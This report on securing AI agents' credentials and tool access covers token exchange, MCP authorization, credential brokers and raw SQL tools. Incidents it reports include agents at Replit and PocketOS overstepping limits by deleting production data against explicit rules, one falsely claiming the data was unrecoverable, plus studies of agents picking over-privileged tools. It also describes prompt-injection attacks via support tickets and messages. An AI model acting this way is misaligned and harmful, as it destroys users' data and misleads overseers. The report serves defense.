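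The best replacement for many shared accounts is to exchange the user's own sign-in for a temporary token, which the next section covers. A company that can't do that can still restrict the shared account. The table compares how the main options would have affected the theft from Drift.

| Control | Effect on the Drift theft | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account for each agent | Doesn't stop the theft, but makes it easier to trace and cut off | Anything within that account's access |
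| A read-only role | Doesn't stop the export, which only needed read access | Copying everything the role can read |
| A role limited to certain records | Protects support cases if the chat agent doesn't need them | Theft of the records it does need |
| A network limit | Stopped the attempt at Okta | Requests from the supplier's own servers |
| A token tied to one application | Makes a stolen token useless by itself | Theft of the token together with its key |
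| Weekly rotation | Helps only if the change comes between the theft and the attack | Anything done before the next change |

A thief can steal customer data through an account with a read-only role, which many companies treat as the safe choice. The role does prevent an agent from deleting records or changing payment details, and Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and writing. But limiting which records the account can read and removing its ability to export thousands of them at once matter more against data theft.

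Cloudflare introduced weekly token rotation after the breach. This would remove leftover tokens like Zscaler's, but it may not have protected Cloudflare's own data, because the attackers exported it less than five days after they first logged in. Attackers who are still inside the supplier's systems can also steal the new token. Rotation works best with a network limit that stops the token from working from other networks.

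Tying a token to one application offers similar protection without a list of addresses. Demonstrating Proof of Possession, for example, requires the application to prove with a secret key that it requested the token. Bradbury argues that this would have avoided the central problem in the Drift breach, because the attackers could not have used the tokens from their own machines. That depends on where the supplier keeps the secret key. Attackers who had reached Drift's cloud environment might have found the key there, or sent their requests from Drift's own servers, which would also have passed Okta's network limit.

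These network and token controls don't stop prompt injection, because the genuine connector sends the malicious request from an approved address with the correct key, so the request passes the checks. The harm then depends on how much the account can read and change, so a company that can't replace a shared account should focus mainly on narrowing that access.

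## Short-lived credentials limited to one task

The connections attackers took over at Drift could last for months, and anyone holding a stolen token could use it. The government agencies instead recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. Standards for issuing such credentials exist, but companies have to combine them themselves, and some are still drafts.

### One token exchange, field by field

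*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines how a program can ask an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, to exchange one token for another suited to a particular job. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as RFC 8693.

Suppose the invoicing company puts an account service, a program that handles requests for customer records, in front of its database and removes the connector's standing credential. At 10:02 the support agent's model generates a call to look up account 2719, which belongs to the customer who complained of being charged twice. The connector requests a token from the company's authorisation server and receives one valid until 10:07.

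| What it records | Field in the request | Field in the new token | Sample value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | `subject_token` | `sub` | Dana |
| The agent acting for her | `actor_token` (optional) | `act` | Support agent |
| The intended service | `audience` or `resource` (optional) | `aud` | Account service |
| The permitted actions | `scope` (optional) | `scope` | `accounts.read` |
| The expiry | None; the authorisation server decides | `exp` | 10:07 |

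The request contains one token that proves the user's identity and another that proves the agent's. The authorisation server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana. Her token can include a `may_act` field that names who may act for her. The server should also make the connector prove its own identity, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

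The account service then checks that the new token is genuine, unexpired and meant for it, and that the scope covers reading. It still has to look up whether Dana may see account 2719. If the request were for an account outside her 120, the service would refuse it.

In a token exchange request, the fields that narrow the access are all optional. The request needs only a marker of its type, the user's token and a label for that token's type. A company can therefore follow the standard and still issue tokens that name no agent and cover far more than the task. To prevent this, it has to set its authorisation server to refuse requests that don't identify the agent and limit access to the task.

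Leaving out the agent's token also means the account service can't distinguish the agent from Dana, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. The service's log would show that Dana opened the account at 10:02, even though the agent opened it for her. With delegation, the token identifies both of them, so an investigator can separate the records Dana opened from those the agent opened for her.

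The agent also has to save a draft reply in the ticketing system, and the connector should request a separate token for that. A token request that lists several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service. One token for reading and writing at both the account service and the ticketing system would therefore let the agent change customer accounts, which it never needs to do.

An attacker who copied the 10:02 token could read Dana's 120 accounts for five minutes and could not use the token anywhere else. An attacker who controlled the connector could reach more accounts, because the connector could keep requesting tokens for every employee signed in at the time. That would still be a smaller loss than at Drift, whose store held long-lived credentials for every customer.

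The sample scope still covers more than the ticket does. To limit the credential to one account, the company could define a scope that includes the account number. The standard allows this because each service chooses its own scope values. As before, the number would have to come from the ticketing system, not the model.

### Tokens that work at only one connector

The Model Context Protocol bases its access rules on OAuth. Its current revision came out on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Under the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a protected connector refuses any request without a token and directs the agent's client program to the right authorisation server. The client must name the connector when it requests a token, and the connector must reject tokens not issued for it.

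This limits where a token works but not who can use it. A thief could still use a stolen token, as happened at Drift, but only at that one connector and only until it expires. The protocol recommends short lifetimes but doesn't require them.

Suppose the connector also needs a payment record from an outside payment company. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the connector from forwarding the token it received from Dana's client program, even though that would be easiest. The connector must instead use a separate token from the payment company's own authorisation server.

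The reason is the confused deputy problem. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* points out that the payment company might treat a forwarded token as the connector's own, or assume that the connector had already checked it. Someone with a token stolen from another service could then send it to the connector and receive payment records, because the payment company trusts the connector. The payment company's log could also attribute the requests to the wrong party.

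A connector can also become a confused deputy when consent is reused across client programs. Some connectors register once with an outside service and use that registration for every client program. If the service has stored Dana's approval of the connector, it may skip the consent screen when an attacker's program requests access through the same connector. The protocol therefore requires these connectors to get the user's consent separately for each client program.

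The ban on forwarding doesn't require the separate token to be in Dana's name. A connector could obey it and still reach the payment company through one powerful service account that it uses for everybody, the design the previous section warned against. Token exchange can prevent this if the payment company accepts tokens that name the user, but the protocol lets whoever builds the connector decide whether to use it.

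The protocol also makes authorisation optional, and its authorisation rules cover connectors that a client program reaches over the web. A connector that runs on an employee's own computer should instead take its credentials from that machine's settings, which may contain a long-lived key.

### Letting the employer's identity provider decide

Under the basic rules, Dana has to approve every connector herself. In a company with 200 employees and 30 connectors, that could mean 6,000 approvals if every employee used every connector, and the security team would have no central place to refuse one. An employee might also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

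The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that gives the decision to the company's identity provider, the service through which employees sign in to their work software. It works in four steps:

1. Dana signs in to the agent's client program through the identity provider, which returns a token confirming who she is.
2. The client program sends this token back and asks for access to a particular connector. The identity provider checks company policy, such as whether Dana's group may use that connector.
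3. If the policy allows it, the identity provider issues an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), a signed statement about Dana.
4. The client program presents the ID-JAG to the connector's authorisation server, which checks it and issues an access token.

Okta's version is called Cross App Access. Atlassian explains that each ID-JAG is for one authorisation server, which keeps control of the access tokens. The identity provider can therefore block Dana's access to a connector, but the connector's owner still decides what her token permits.

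*EMA Readiness*, a June 2026 post on the developer site DEV, dates the extension's stable release to 18 June and describes the ID-JAG as a draft adopted by an IETF working group. The draft can still change before it becomes a standard, but companies are already using the extension. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol list Okta as the first identity provider to support it, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code as client programs, and seven connector suppliers, including Atlassian, Figma and Linear. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, reports that Datadog, Notion and Slack joined when Anthropic made the feature generally available in Claude.

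The extension works only if all three parties support it. A company whose identity provider or main connectors don't support it has to keep the individual approvals, at least for those services. An interest group within the Model Context Protocol project exists largely to find out where independent versions fail to work together.

This is a clear improvement for the people who manage access. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes how access can follow an employee's role, so Dana's can change when she moves to another team. But the extension also makes it easier to give an agent all of an employee's access. Its maintainers want each person's client program to be connected, with no extra steps, to all the tools and data that person may use. That gives the support agent access to Dana's 120 accounts and every other system her role covers before she has asked it to do anything.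 A company that adopts the extension still needs a narrower token for each task.

### NIST's proposed demonstration

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to test how these parts fit together. The cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide. The example uses are agents that do everyday office work, respond to security alerts, or write and release software.

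The project would draw on OAuth, the Model Context Protocol, SPIFFE and SCIM. SPIFFE gives running programs an identity they can prove cryptographically. SCIM automates creating and removing accounts, which could help with credentials that remain after the agents they were made for are gone.

The February 2026 document is a draft concept paper. NIST took comments on it from 5 February to 2 April to help decide whether a demonstration was the right response and what the demonstration should cover. The paper consists mostly of questions, such as how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. Another is what should happen when an agent combines records that are harmless separately but sensitive together. A token for each record wouldn't solve that problem, because every request would be legitimate.

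The project would not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, at least initially. It would also exclude systems that only retrieve documents for a model to answer from, which include many company search assistants.

### Keeping keys away from the model

A short-lived token can still leak if the model can read it. If an employee pastes a key into a chat, copies may end up in the conversation history, logs, error messages, the agent's memory and code the agent writes. A prompt injection could then make the agent reveal the key or use it elsewhere.

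A credential broker, also called a vault, avoids this by holding the credential outside the model and the code it runs. The agent names the connector to use, and the broker adds the credential to the outgoing request. A well-designed broker adds it only to requests sent to that connector's address.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested a broker called Corvic Security Vault on 27 September 2026. All five researchers work at Corvic AI, which makes the broker, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They ran the tests in their own account.

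The researchers ran code in the isolated environment where Corvic's agents execute programs, once with access to a connector for FRED, an economic data service, and once with access to a connector for GitHub. Before running the 16 checks, they wrote down the secure outcome they expected from each. The checks searched for credentials where programs often keep them, and sent requests to services that return whatever they receive, which would have exposed any key the broker attached to the wrong request. The researchers also called unrelated services to see whether the broker would log them in.

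All 16 checks had the expected outcome. The GitHub connector worked without exposing a key to the code, and no credential turned up in the places searched or at the other services. The FRED connector failed because the service requires its key in the web address, but the broker was configured to send it elsewhere in the request.

Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately because nothing leaked, but it weakens the FRED run as evidence. They included calls that should succeed because, if every call fails, a secure broker looks the same as a disconnected one. In the FRED run, that call failed, so the evidence that the broker delivers a key to the right service and keeps it from others comes mainly from the GitHub run, which used one connector, two services that return what they receive and one unrelated service.

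The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They didn't test what happens when a service redirects a request to another address, whether attackers could capture the tokens used to renew access, or whether the broker keeps different customers' keys apart. They also ran a fixed list of checks and didn't test a model under attack. They suggest testing the broker next with an established set of prompt injection attacks, which would be far more informative for a company deciding whether to rely on a broker.

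Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding a broker, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The scores are their own judgments, but the pattern is convincing. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connector with too much access fell only from 20 to 15. If a broker at the invoicing company held the administrator key, an attacker could not steal the key through a hostile ticket, but could still use one to make the agent ask the broker for access to any of the 4,000 customers.

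A broker is also another store of credentials, like those at Drift and Composio. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a host for AI models and applications, which disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored there. A broker is safer if it requests a new token for each task, because its store then holds fewer long-lived keys for a thief to steal.

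### Permissions that are too broad or pile up

A program can request only the scopes that a service offers. If the payment company offers one scope for reading payments and another for everything else, an agent that needs to issue a refund must also be given permission to cancel subscriptions. The invoicing company can add finer scopes to its own account service, but for an outside service it has to enforce the narrower limit in its connector, for example by giving the model only a refund tool.

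The Model Context Protocol's rules can also widen access. When a connector doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client program should, under the protocol, request every scope the connector lists. The rationale is that a general-purpose program can't judge which scopes matter, so the user or the authorisation server should decide. This is weak protection, because a support worker shown 15 permissions has no better basis for choosing. The protocol's security guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake and recommends that connectors start with a minimal set.

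If a later action needs more access, the client program should request a new token that combines the new scope with those it requested before. This saves the user from repeated approvals, but permissions accumulate. Suppose Dana's agent reads accounts at nine and gets permission to edit billing addresses at eleven. When it opens a hostile ticket at three, its token may still allow both, although the ticket needs only reading. Combining scopes is a recommendation, so a company can set its client program to start each ticket with minimal access. Staff would then see more prompts unless the company automates approvals through policy.

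### After the task stops

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily cancel its tokens. Jones and colleagues describe a token exchange as a one-time event that doesn't closely link the old token to the new one. If Dana notices something odd at 10:03 and signs out, the token issued at 10:02 may still work until 10:07, because cancelling her sign-in token doesn't cancel the tokens derived from it unless the company has built that in.

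If the agent can read two accounts a second, it can read all 120 of Dana's accounts in one minute, so cutting the token's life from five minutes to one would protect none of them. A token limited to the ticket's account would expose only that account, whether it lasted a minute or a day. A company that can improve either the token's lifetime or its scope, but not both, should therefore narrow the scope.

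The account service can also use token introspection, another OAuth standard, to check with the authorisation server that a token is still valid before answering each request. A cancelled token is then rejected at the next request. The check slows every lookup, and the agent stops working whenever the authorisation server is down.

Under the Model Context Protocol's identity-provider route, revoking an employee's access probably takes effect immediately only for new tokens, although the documentation says revocation is immediate. In the published sequence, the client program calls the connector repeatedly with a token from the connector's own authorisation server, without returning to the identity provider each time. An existing token should therefore keep working until it expires, unless the identity provider also notifies that server.

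Long tasks can outlast short-lived tokens. An agent that spends three hours reconciling invoices will need many new tokens, and Dana may have gone home before it finishes. The token exchange standard allows a refresh token for work that continues without the user, though it expects servers not to issue one in ordinary cases. A company that issues refresh tokens for overnight work has again created a credential that a thief could use for a long time, even if it gives narrower access than Drift's did.

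### Passing work to other agents

An agent may hand part of a task to another agent. If the support agent asks a billing agent to check the double charge, the billing agent exchanges the token it receives for its own token, which lists Dana as the user, the billing agent as the current actor and the support agent as an earlier actor.

Surapani and colleagues argue that authority should narrow with each step in such a chain. The exchange standard permits narrowing but leaves it to the authorisation server. For example, Dana and the billing agent might both be allowed to read accounts and issue refunds, while the support agent may only read accounts. If the authorisation server considers only Dana's and the billing agent's permissions, the new token permits refunds. An attacker could then use a hostile ticket to make the support agent pass a refund request to the billing agent, even though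 the support agent can't issue refunds itself. If the server grants only what all three may do, the billing agent can only read the account.

The authorisation server has to apply this limit when it issues the token. Under the standard, the account service must base its decision on the user and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. Dana and the billing agent may both issue refunds, so the service would have no basis for refusing the request.

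Different systems also record these chains in different ways. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format for recording the user, the agents and the type of each, which would help investigators when a task crosses several companies' systems. It is an individual proposal, published on 30 April 2026 and due to expire on 1 November unless McGuinness renews it. It doesn't set rules for deciding whether an agent may act for a person, so companies would still have to write the policy that keeps the billing agent from issuing the refund.

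### A valid token for an unwanted action

Suppose the company does all of this well, and the agent has a token in Dana's name that expires in five minutes and permits one refund on account 2719. The customer paid $40 twice, so the right refund is $40. Text in the ticket leads the model to refund $400 instead, and the payment goes through because the user, agent, service, scope and expiry are all correct.

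Surapani and colleagues therefore decide at each tool call whether that particular action is within what the person delegated. Under the protocol's security guidance, a connector likewise shouldn't treat the scopes in a token as sufficient without its own checks.

The company could issue a token whose scope permits a refund of up to $40. But something other than the model would have to work out the $40 first, from the payment record and not from the ticket. A simple program could do that for a duplicate charge, but then the company might not need an agent to issue the refund. For a complaint about poor service, the right amount is a matter of judgment that no program can calculate in advance, so the company has to choose between setting a fixed ceiling and having a person approve each refund.

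## Raw database tools: a leaked support table and deleted production data

The wrong refund came from a single number that the model chose. A raw database tool lets the model write the whole command in SQL, a language for reading, changing and deleting records. The command then runs with all the rights of the connector's credential. Developers like these tools because an agent can use one to answer almost any question about the data, but the agent can also use it to copy a private table or delete a live one.

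### How a support ticket could expose a private table

Supabase hosts databases for app developers, and its MCP server lets a coding agent work on those databases. In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis showed that a customer of an app could use this server to obtain private data.

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) summarises a demonstration in which a developer asks Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains a prompt injection, which causes the agent to read a private table of integration tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message, where the customer can read them.

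Three permissions combined to make this possible:

- The agent could read private tables, because it used a Supabase key that bypasses row-level security.
- It could read text that customers had written.
- It could write to the support messages, which customers can see.

Each permission has an ordinary use, and removing any one would have blocked this attack. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out a "lethal trifecta". He notes that most such attacks depend on a user connecting several MCP servers that each supply a part. Supabase's server could supply all three by itself.

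### Supabase's reply

A Supabase engineer replied in July 2025 on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The company had already started to recommend read-only access and to wrap query results in text that discourages the model from following instructions in the data, and it had tested this defence on weaker models. The engineer reported that the published attacks no longer worked, but called the measures mitigations and said that any database with private data was still at risk. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered the company's messages.

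By September, Supabase was more direct. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) acknowledged that the company's guardrails had reduced the risk but not eliminated it, and advised developers never to connect AI agents directly to production data, the live data that a business and its customers depend on. It also acknowledged that many would do so anyway, because people who build apps by prompting an AI often work alone, with no security team or separate test database.

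Supabase disputed some of the criticism. It knew of no customer who had lost data this way, so the case remains a demonstration. It also said that its MCP server doesn't bypass row-level security, but acknowledged that the server can run with higher privileges, as it did here. The claim about row-level security is technically accurate but not very reassuring, because the database doesn't apply those rules to anyone with an exempt key.

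Supabase has also extended the server's read-only mode. It once covered only the database tools, so an agent in that mode could still create new projects, according to Archestra's *Connect Supabase to your AI assistants*, a copy of older instructions for the server. The mode now disables all tools that change anything, including those that pause a project or delete a branch (a separate copy of the database for development). If the client program supports it, the server can also ask the user to confirm SQL before running it, but Supabase warns that this doesn't replace manual approval.

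Much still depends on the developer. The plain connection address allows writing and reaches every project in the organisation, although the addresses that Supabase's dashboard generates limit the connection to reading from one project. In 2025 the company said it was working on tokens with finer permissions. In May 2026 it was still telling developers who registered their own client program to grant it write access to every available scope.

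### Replit: a test database that was also the live one

Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had been building an app this way for nine days when the agent deleted the app's production database. SaaStr lost 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

The agent had direct access to live data because Replit used a single database for development and production, which Lemkin hadn't realised. SaaStr had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code. SaaStr says the agent ran the destructive commands after some of its queries returned nothing.

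The agent then said the data was unrecoverable, though Lemkin recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr calls the agent's statement a lie, but it also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation, which seems enough to explain the false statement. Either way, a company shouldn't ask the agent that deleted its data whether the data can be restored.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post on 20 July that NDTV reproduced, and promised a refund and an investigation. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described this change as in beta that month. Replit also improved its restore function and planned a mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. SaaStr doubted that this mode would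 enforce a real freeze.

Separating development and production databases is the most valuable of these changes because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Since December 2025, Replit has run development databases on its own infrastructure, while production databases run on Neon, a separate database service. But Replit also advises users to check whether their app connects to another database through a credential they added themselves. If the test version and the live app share that credential, an agent working on the test version can still change live data.

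### PocketOS: a database and its backups in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its database with Railway, a hosting provider. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a little over a day later.

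A Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system. It tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It found the Railway key it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that key to add and remove web domains. With a single request, the agent deleted the production volume and the backups stored in it.

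Crane says that both Cursor's rules and the project's rules told the agent not to do such things. When he asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation. The rule it quoted was about destructive git commands, which change the stored history of code, so a strict reader could say that it didn't cover a hosting provider. Rules written for a model tend to have gaps like this. Crane concludes that such rules are advisory and that the services an agent connects to must enforce the limits.

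The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab later wrote for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that Railway had recovered the database and the customer had all its data back. When Tom's Hardware covered the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement.

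Crane says that every Railway token had full power over everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, limited to one project or one environment, but that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that the token creation page didn't make the difference obvious. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But Abdelwahab describes limits only on where the narrower tokens work, not on which actions they allow, so a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production data.

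Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but its programming interface deleted volumes at once. The company knew this. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee told another customer that deletions made through the interface were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the interface, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) records, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. This is an improvement, but a deletion at six on Friday evening still becomes permanent before anybody arrives on Monday. The window also covers only whole volumes, so it wouldn't help a company whose agent had deleted records inside a database, as happened to SaaStr.

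Similar mistakes have continued. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one in July and that backups saved only part of the data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a developer's Reddit post about a coding agent that had instructions to leave the working files alone. The agent's test copy contained 614 folders that were links to the live files. When the agent cleared out the copy, it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of harm by agents with no attacker involved, so the PocketOS and SaaStr incidents are not isolated. However, Cyera sells data security, and a list of known cases can't show how often agents go wrong.

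### Why nobody can review a raw SQL tool in advance

A security team approves a tool based on what it can do, but the effect of a raw SQL tool depends on the query the model writes when it calls the tool. The same tool can list one customer's invoices in one call and empty the invoice table in the next, and the description the team approved is accurate for both.

Searching each query for forbidden words doesn't solve this. Databases can store small programs that a query calls by name, so a query that looks like a read can change data. The Supabase demonstration needed only one read and one added message, both of which a developer might normally want. The team can review only the credential, since the tool can do whatever the credential permits. Railway's interface isn't SQL, but it also accepted any operation from the holder of a valid token.

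Supabase recommends that a person approve each call, but warns that people tire of approving and that part of a call may be off the screen. A request to save a draft on one ticket is also quicker and easier to review than forty lines of SQL, where the reviewer has to notice that one line reads the token table.

Suppose the invoicing company from the first section considers giving its support agent a raw SQL tool alongside `get_invoices`, a function that takes an account number and returns that account's latest invoices.

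| Reviewer's question | Raw SQL tool with the administrator key | `get_invoices` |
|---|---|---|
| What can it read? | Every table | Four columns of the invoice records |
| Can it change anything? | Yes, everything | No |
| How much can it return at once? | All 200,000 records | 50 rows |
| How many different valid requests are there? | No limit | 4,000, one for each account |

A tester could run all 4,000 valid requests in an afternoon and check every answer. No amount of testing would cover the raw tool.

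### A narrower design for the support agent

A developer writes the SQL inside `get_invoices` once, and the model supplies only the account number. The program sends that number to the database separately from the command, so a ticket can't cause an SQL injection. (The company can also take the account number out of the model's hands, as a later section explains.)

The function runs under a database account whose only permission is to read one view, a stored query that programs can read as if it were a table. The view shows the invoice number, date, amount and payment status. It leaves out card details, staff notes and any table of tokens, so a manipulated agent can't retrieve them.

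Row-level security then limits the result to Dana's 120 customers, if the connector passes on her identity. A view can bypass this limit. In PostgreSQL, the database software that Supabase uses, a view normally reads the underlying tables with its owner's rights, not those of the user who queries it. If the owner is an administrator who is exempt from row-level security, the view returns everybody's rows even though the rules appear to be switched on. Developers can change a setting so that the view uses the querying user's rights, and the company should test this by requesting a customer account that Dana may not see.

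The limit of 50 rows stops a single call from returning the whole table, but an agent could still collect 6,000 records by calling the function once for each of Dana's customers. The connector should therefore also count the rows returned for each ticket and stop at, say, 100. A hostile ticket could then expose at most two full accounts, and Dana could still deal with a customer who has a subsidiary.

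For changes, the agent gets a function that proposes a credit but not one that issues it. The proposal goes into a queue, and a person approves it on a screen that shows the amount, the account and the original charge as recorded in the database. If the screen showed only the agent's summary, the approver would have no independent record to check it against.

Developers at the company need more than this, and some of them need the token table. Tansive, which makes software for controlling what AI tools may do, tried giving one coding agent different roles. The role that could read tokens could not query any table containing text from users, so no single session could read both private tokens and hostile tickets. Tansive's product was at an early stage, but the rule is simple enough to set up with ordinary database permissions.

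Finally, the company needs backups that none of the agent's keys can reach. PocketOS kept its backups in the volume they were meant to protect, and the same credential gave access to both. The invoicing company could send a copy each night to a storage account at another provider, using a key that can add copies but not delete them and that isn't stored on any developer's laptop. It would still lose up to a day's work after a deletion. It should also practise restoring the data, since PocketOS learned the age of its newest usable backup only when it needed one.

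### What analysts lose

Suppose a billing fault is charging some customers twice, and an analyst wants to know whether customers who switched to annual billing in June are more likely to be affected. An agent with a raw SQL tool could answer in a minute. If the agent has only fixed functions, it will have none that covers this question, because nobody foresaw it. The analyst then has to ask a developer for a new function and may wait until the following week, while the fault affects more customers.

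A commenter on Hacker News noted that SQL lets a model do things nobody has written an interface for, but that adding permission checks to arbitrary queries is hard. Writing hundreds of functions instead doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model has to choose among all the tools it is offered. Supabase leaves its storage tools off by default to limit how many tools the model is offered.

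The best compromise is a copy of the data on a separate server, with names, email addresses and payment details removed or replaced. The agent can run any SQL on the copy, and if it deletes something by mistake, the only loss is the time needed to make a new one. But a copy made at midnight contains nothing about a fault that began at nine in the morning, and scrambled email addresses can't be matched against a list from another system unless both used the same scrambling. Free text is hard to clean, as Cloudflare found when it searched its support cases for keys that customers had pasted in, and it may also contain prompt injections. The copy should therefore leave out ticket text unless the analyst needs it.

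For questions about this morning's data, the agent can write the query without running it. It needs only the names of the tables and columns, so it never reads a ticket. The analyst runs the query under their own account. This is slower, and an analyst who can't read SQL can't check the query before running it, but the database still limits them to the records they are allowed to see.

### What a read-only rule fails to stop

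Read-only access would have blocked the Supabase demonstration, because the agent could not have written the tokens into the ticket. Pomerium, which sells access gateways, considers that write the worst step for the same reason. Read-only access would also have prevented the SaaStr deletion if it had applied to the agent's database account.

But Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode. The agent can read every table its account covers, and if the developer has also connected it to email, a web browser or a code repository, the tokens can leak through any of these. Even Dana's support agent could leak them through its drafts. Willison considers even a read-only connection to a production database an enormous risk and urged Supabase to say so more clearly in its documentation.

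A query that only reads data can also do damage without leaking any. For example, a badly written query that compares every invoice with every other invoice can slow the live database for minutes, leaving customers unable to pay their bills. Either a time limit on each query or running the agent's queries on a copy of the database prevents most of this.

At PocketOS, the agent deleted the disk that held the database, going through the hosting provider with a key that somebody had left in a file. A read-only database account wouldn't have helped, because the agent never sent the database a command.

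## Checking each tool call outside the model

Narrow functions and short-lived credentials limit what an agent can do, but the model still picks among the remaining tools and fills in their arguments. In several research designs, an ordinary program checks each proposed call against a set of rules, then runs or refuses it.

### How well agents limit themselves

Such a program would matter less if agents kept to the least privileged tool that does the job. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), using 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three gave ordinary access and three gave more than the task needed. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal HR system or write directly to the employee database, which skips the usual checks.

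The ordinary tools returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection. The researchers counted a task against an agent if it used a stronger tool within five turns, before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Most of these agents didn't start with the strongest tool. GPT-5.2 started with it in five tasks, but moved to a stronger tool in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* The models chose a stronger tool first in only 0.2% to 12.9% of tasks. Qwen3-8B chose a stronger tool in 8.1% of tasks when every tool worked and in 56.6% when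 the ordinary ones failed at first.

The rates also depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the repeat. The measure misses some unnecessary uses of stronger tools, because an agent passes if it tries each ordinary tool once before using a stronger one, even if a second try would have worked. Kimi K2.5 failed the test in 18.0% of tasks but used a stronger tool at some point in 87.3%. At a real company, such an agent might switch to an administrator tool after a brief fault in the account service.

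Parkinson and colleagues also tried adding a note to each tool's description that gave its level of access and a cost from 1 to 10. This lowered the failure rate by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models then tried all the ordinary tools before moving to a stronger one. Combining the notes with an instruction to follow least privilege worked better. Qwen3.5-397B then completed 51.1% of tasks without a stronger tool, up from 18.8%. It still did not manage this on nearly half of the tasks, and the researchers recommend the notes only as an addition to enforcement outside the model.

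General safety training may not help either. Yang and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests raised its rate of choosing stronger tools from 50.4% to 60.7%.

### CaMeL: a plan that a ticket can't change

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted text. Ji, Wu and colleagues describe its two models in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026). A privileged model sees only the user's request and plans the sequence of tool calls, while a quarantined model only processes text.

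Suppose Dana asks the support agent to draft a reply to ticket 5512, which is about a double charge. The privileged model hasn't seen the ticket, but her request tells it enough to write a plan:

1. Fetch ticket 5512 and the account number that the ticketing system recorded for its sender.
2. Call `get_invoices` with that account number.
3. Give the ticket and the invoices to the quarantined model and ask for a reply.
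4. Save the reply as a draft on ticket 5512.

The ticket contains instructions for the agent to fetch another customer's invoices and issue a credit. Only the quarantined model reads this text, and it has no tools. The plan has no step for issuing credits, and the attacker can't add one. The attacker can still influence the wording of the draft, which Dana reads before she sends it.

A fixed plan doesn't protect the values that pass through it. Ji and colleagues showed this in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message that replaced the ID, so the agent ran every step in the planned order but gave the attacker access instead.

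### Labels that record where a value came from

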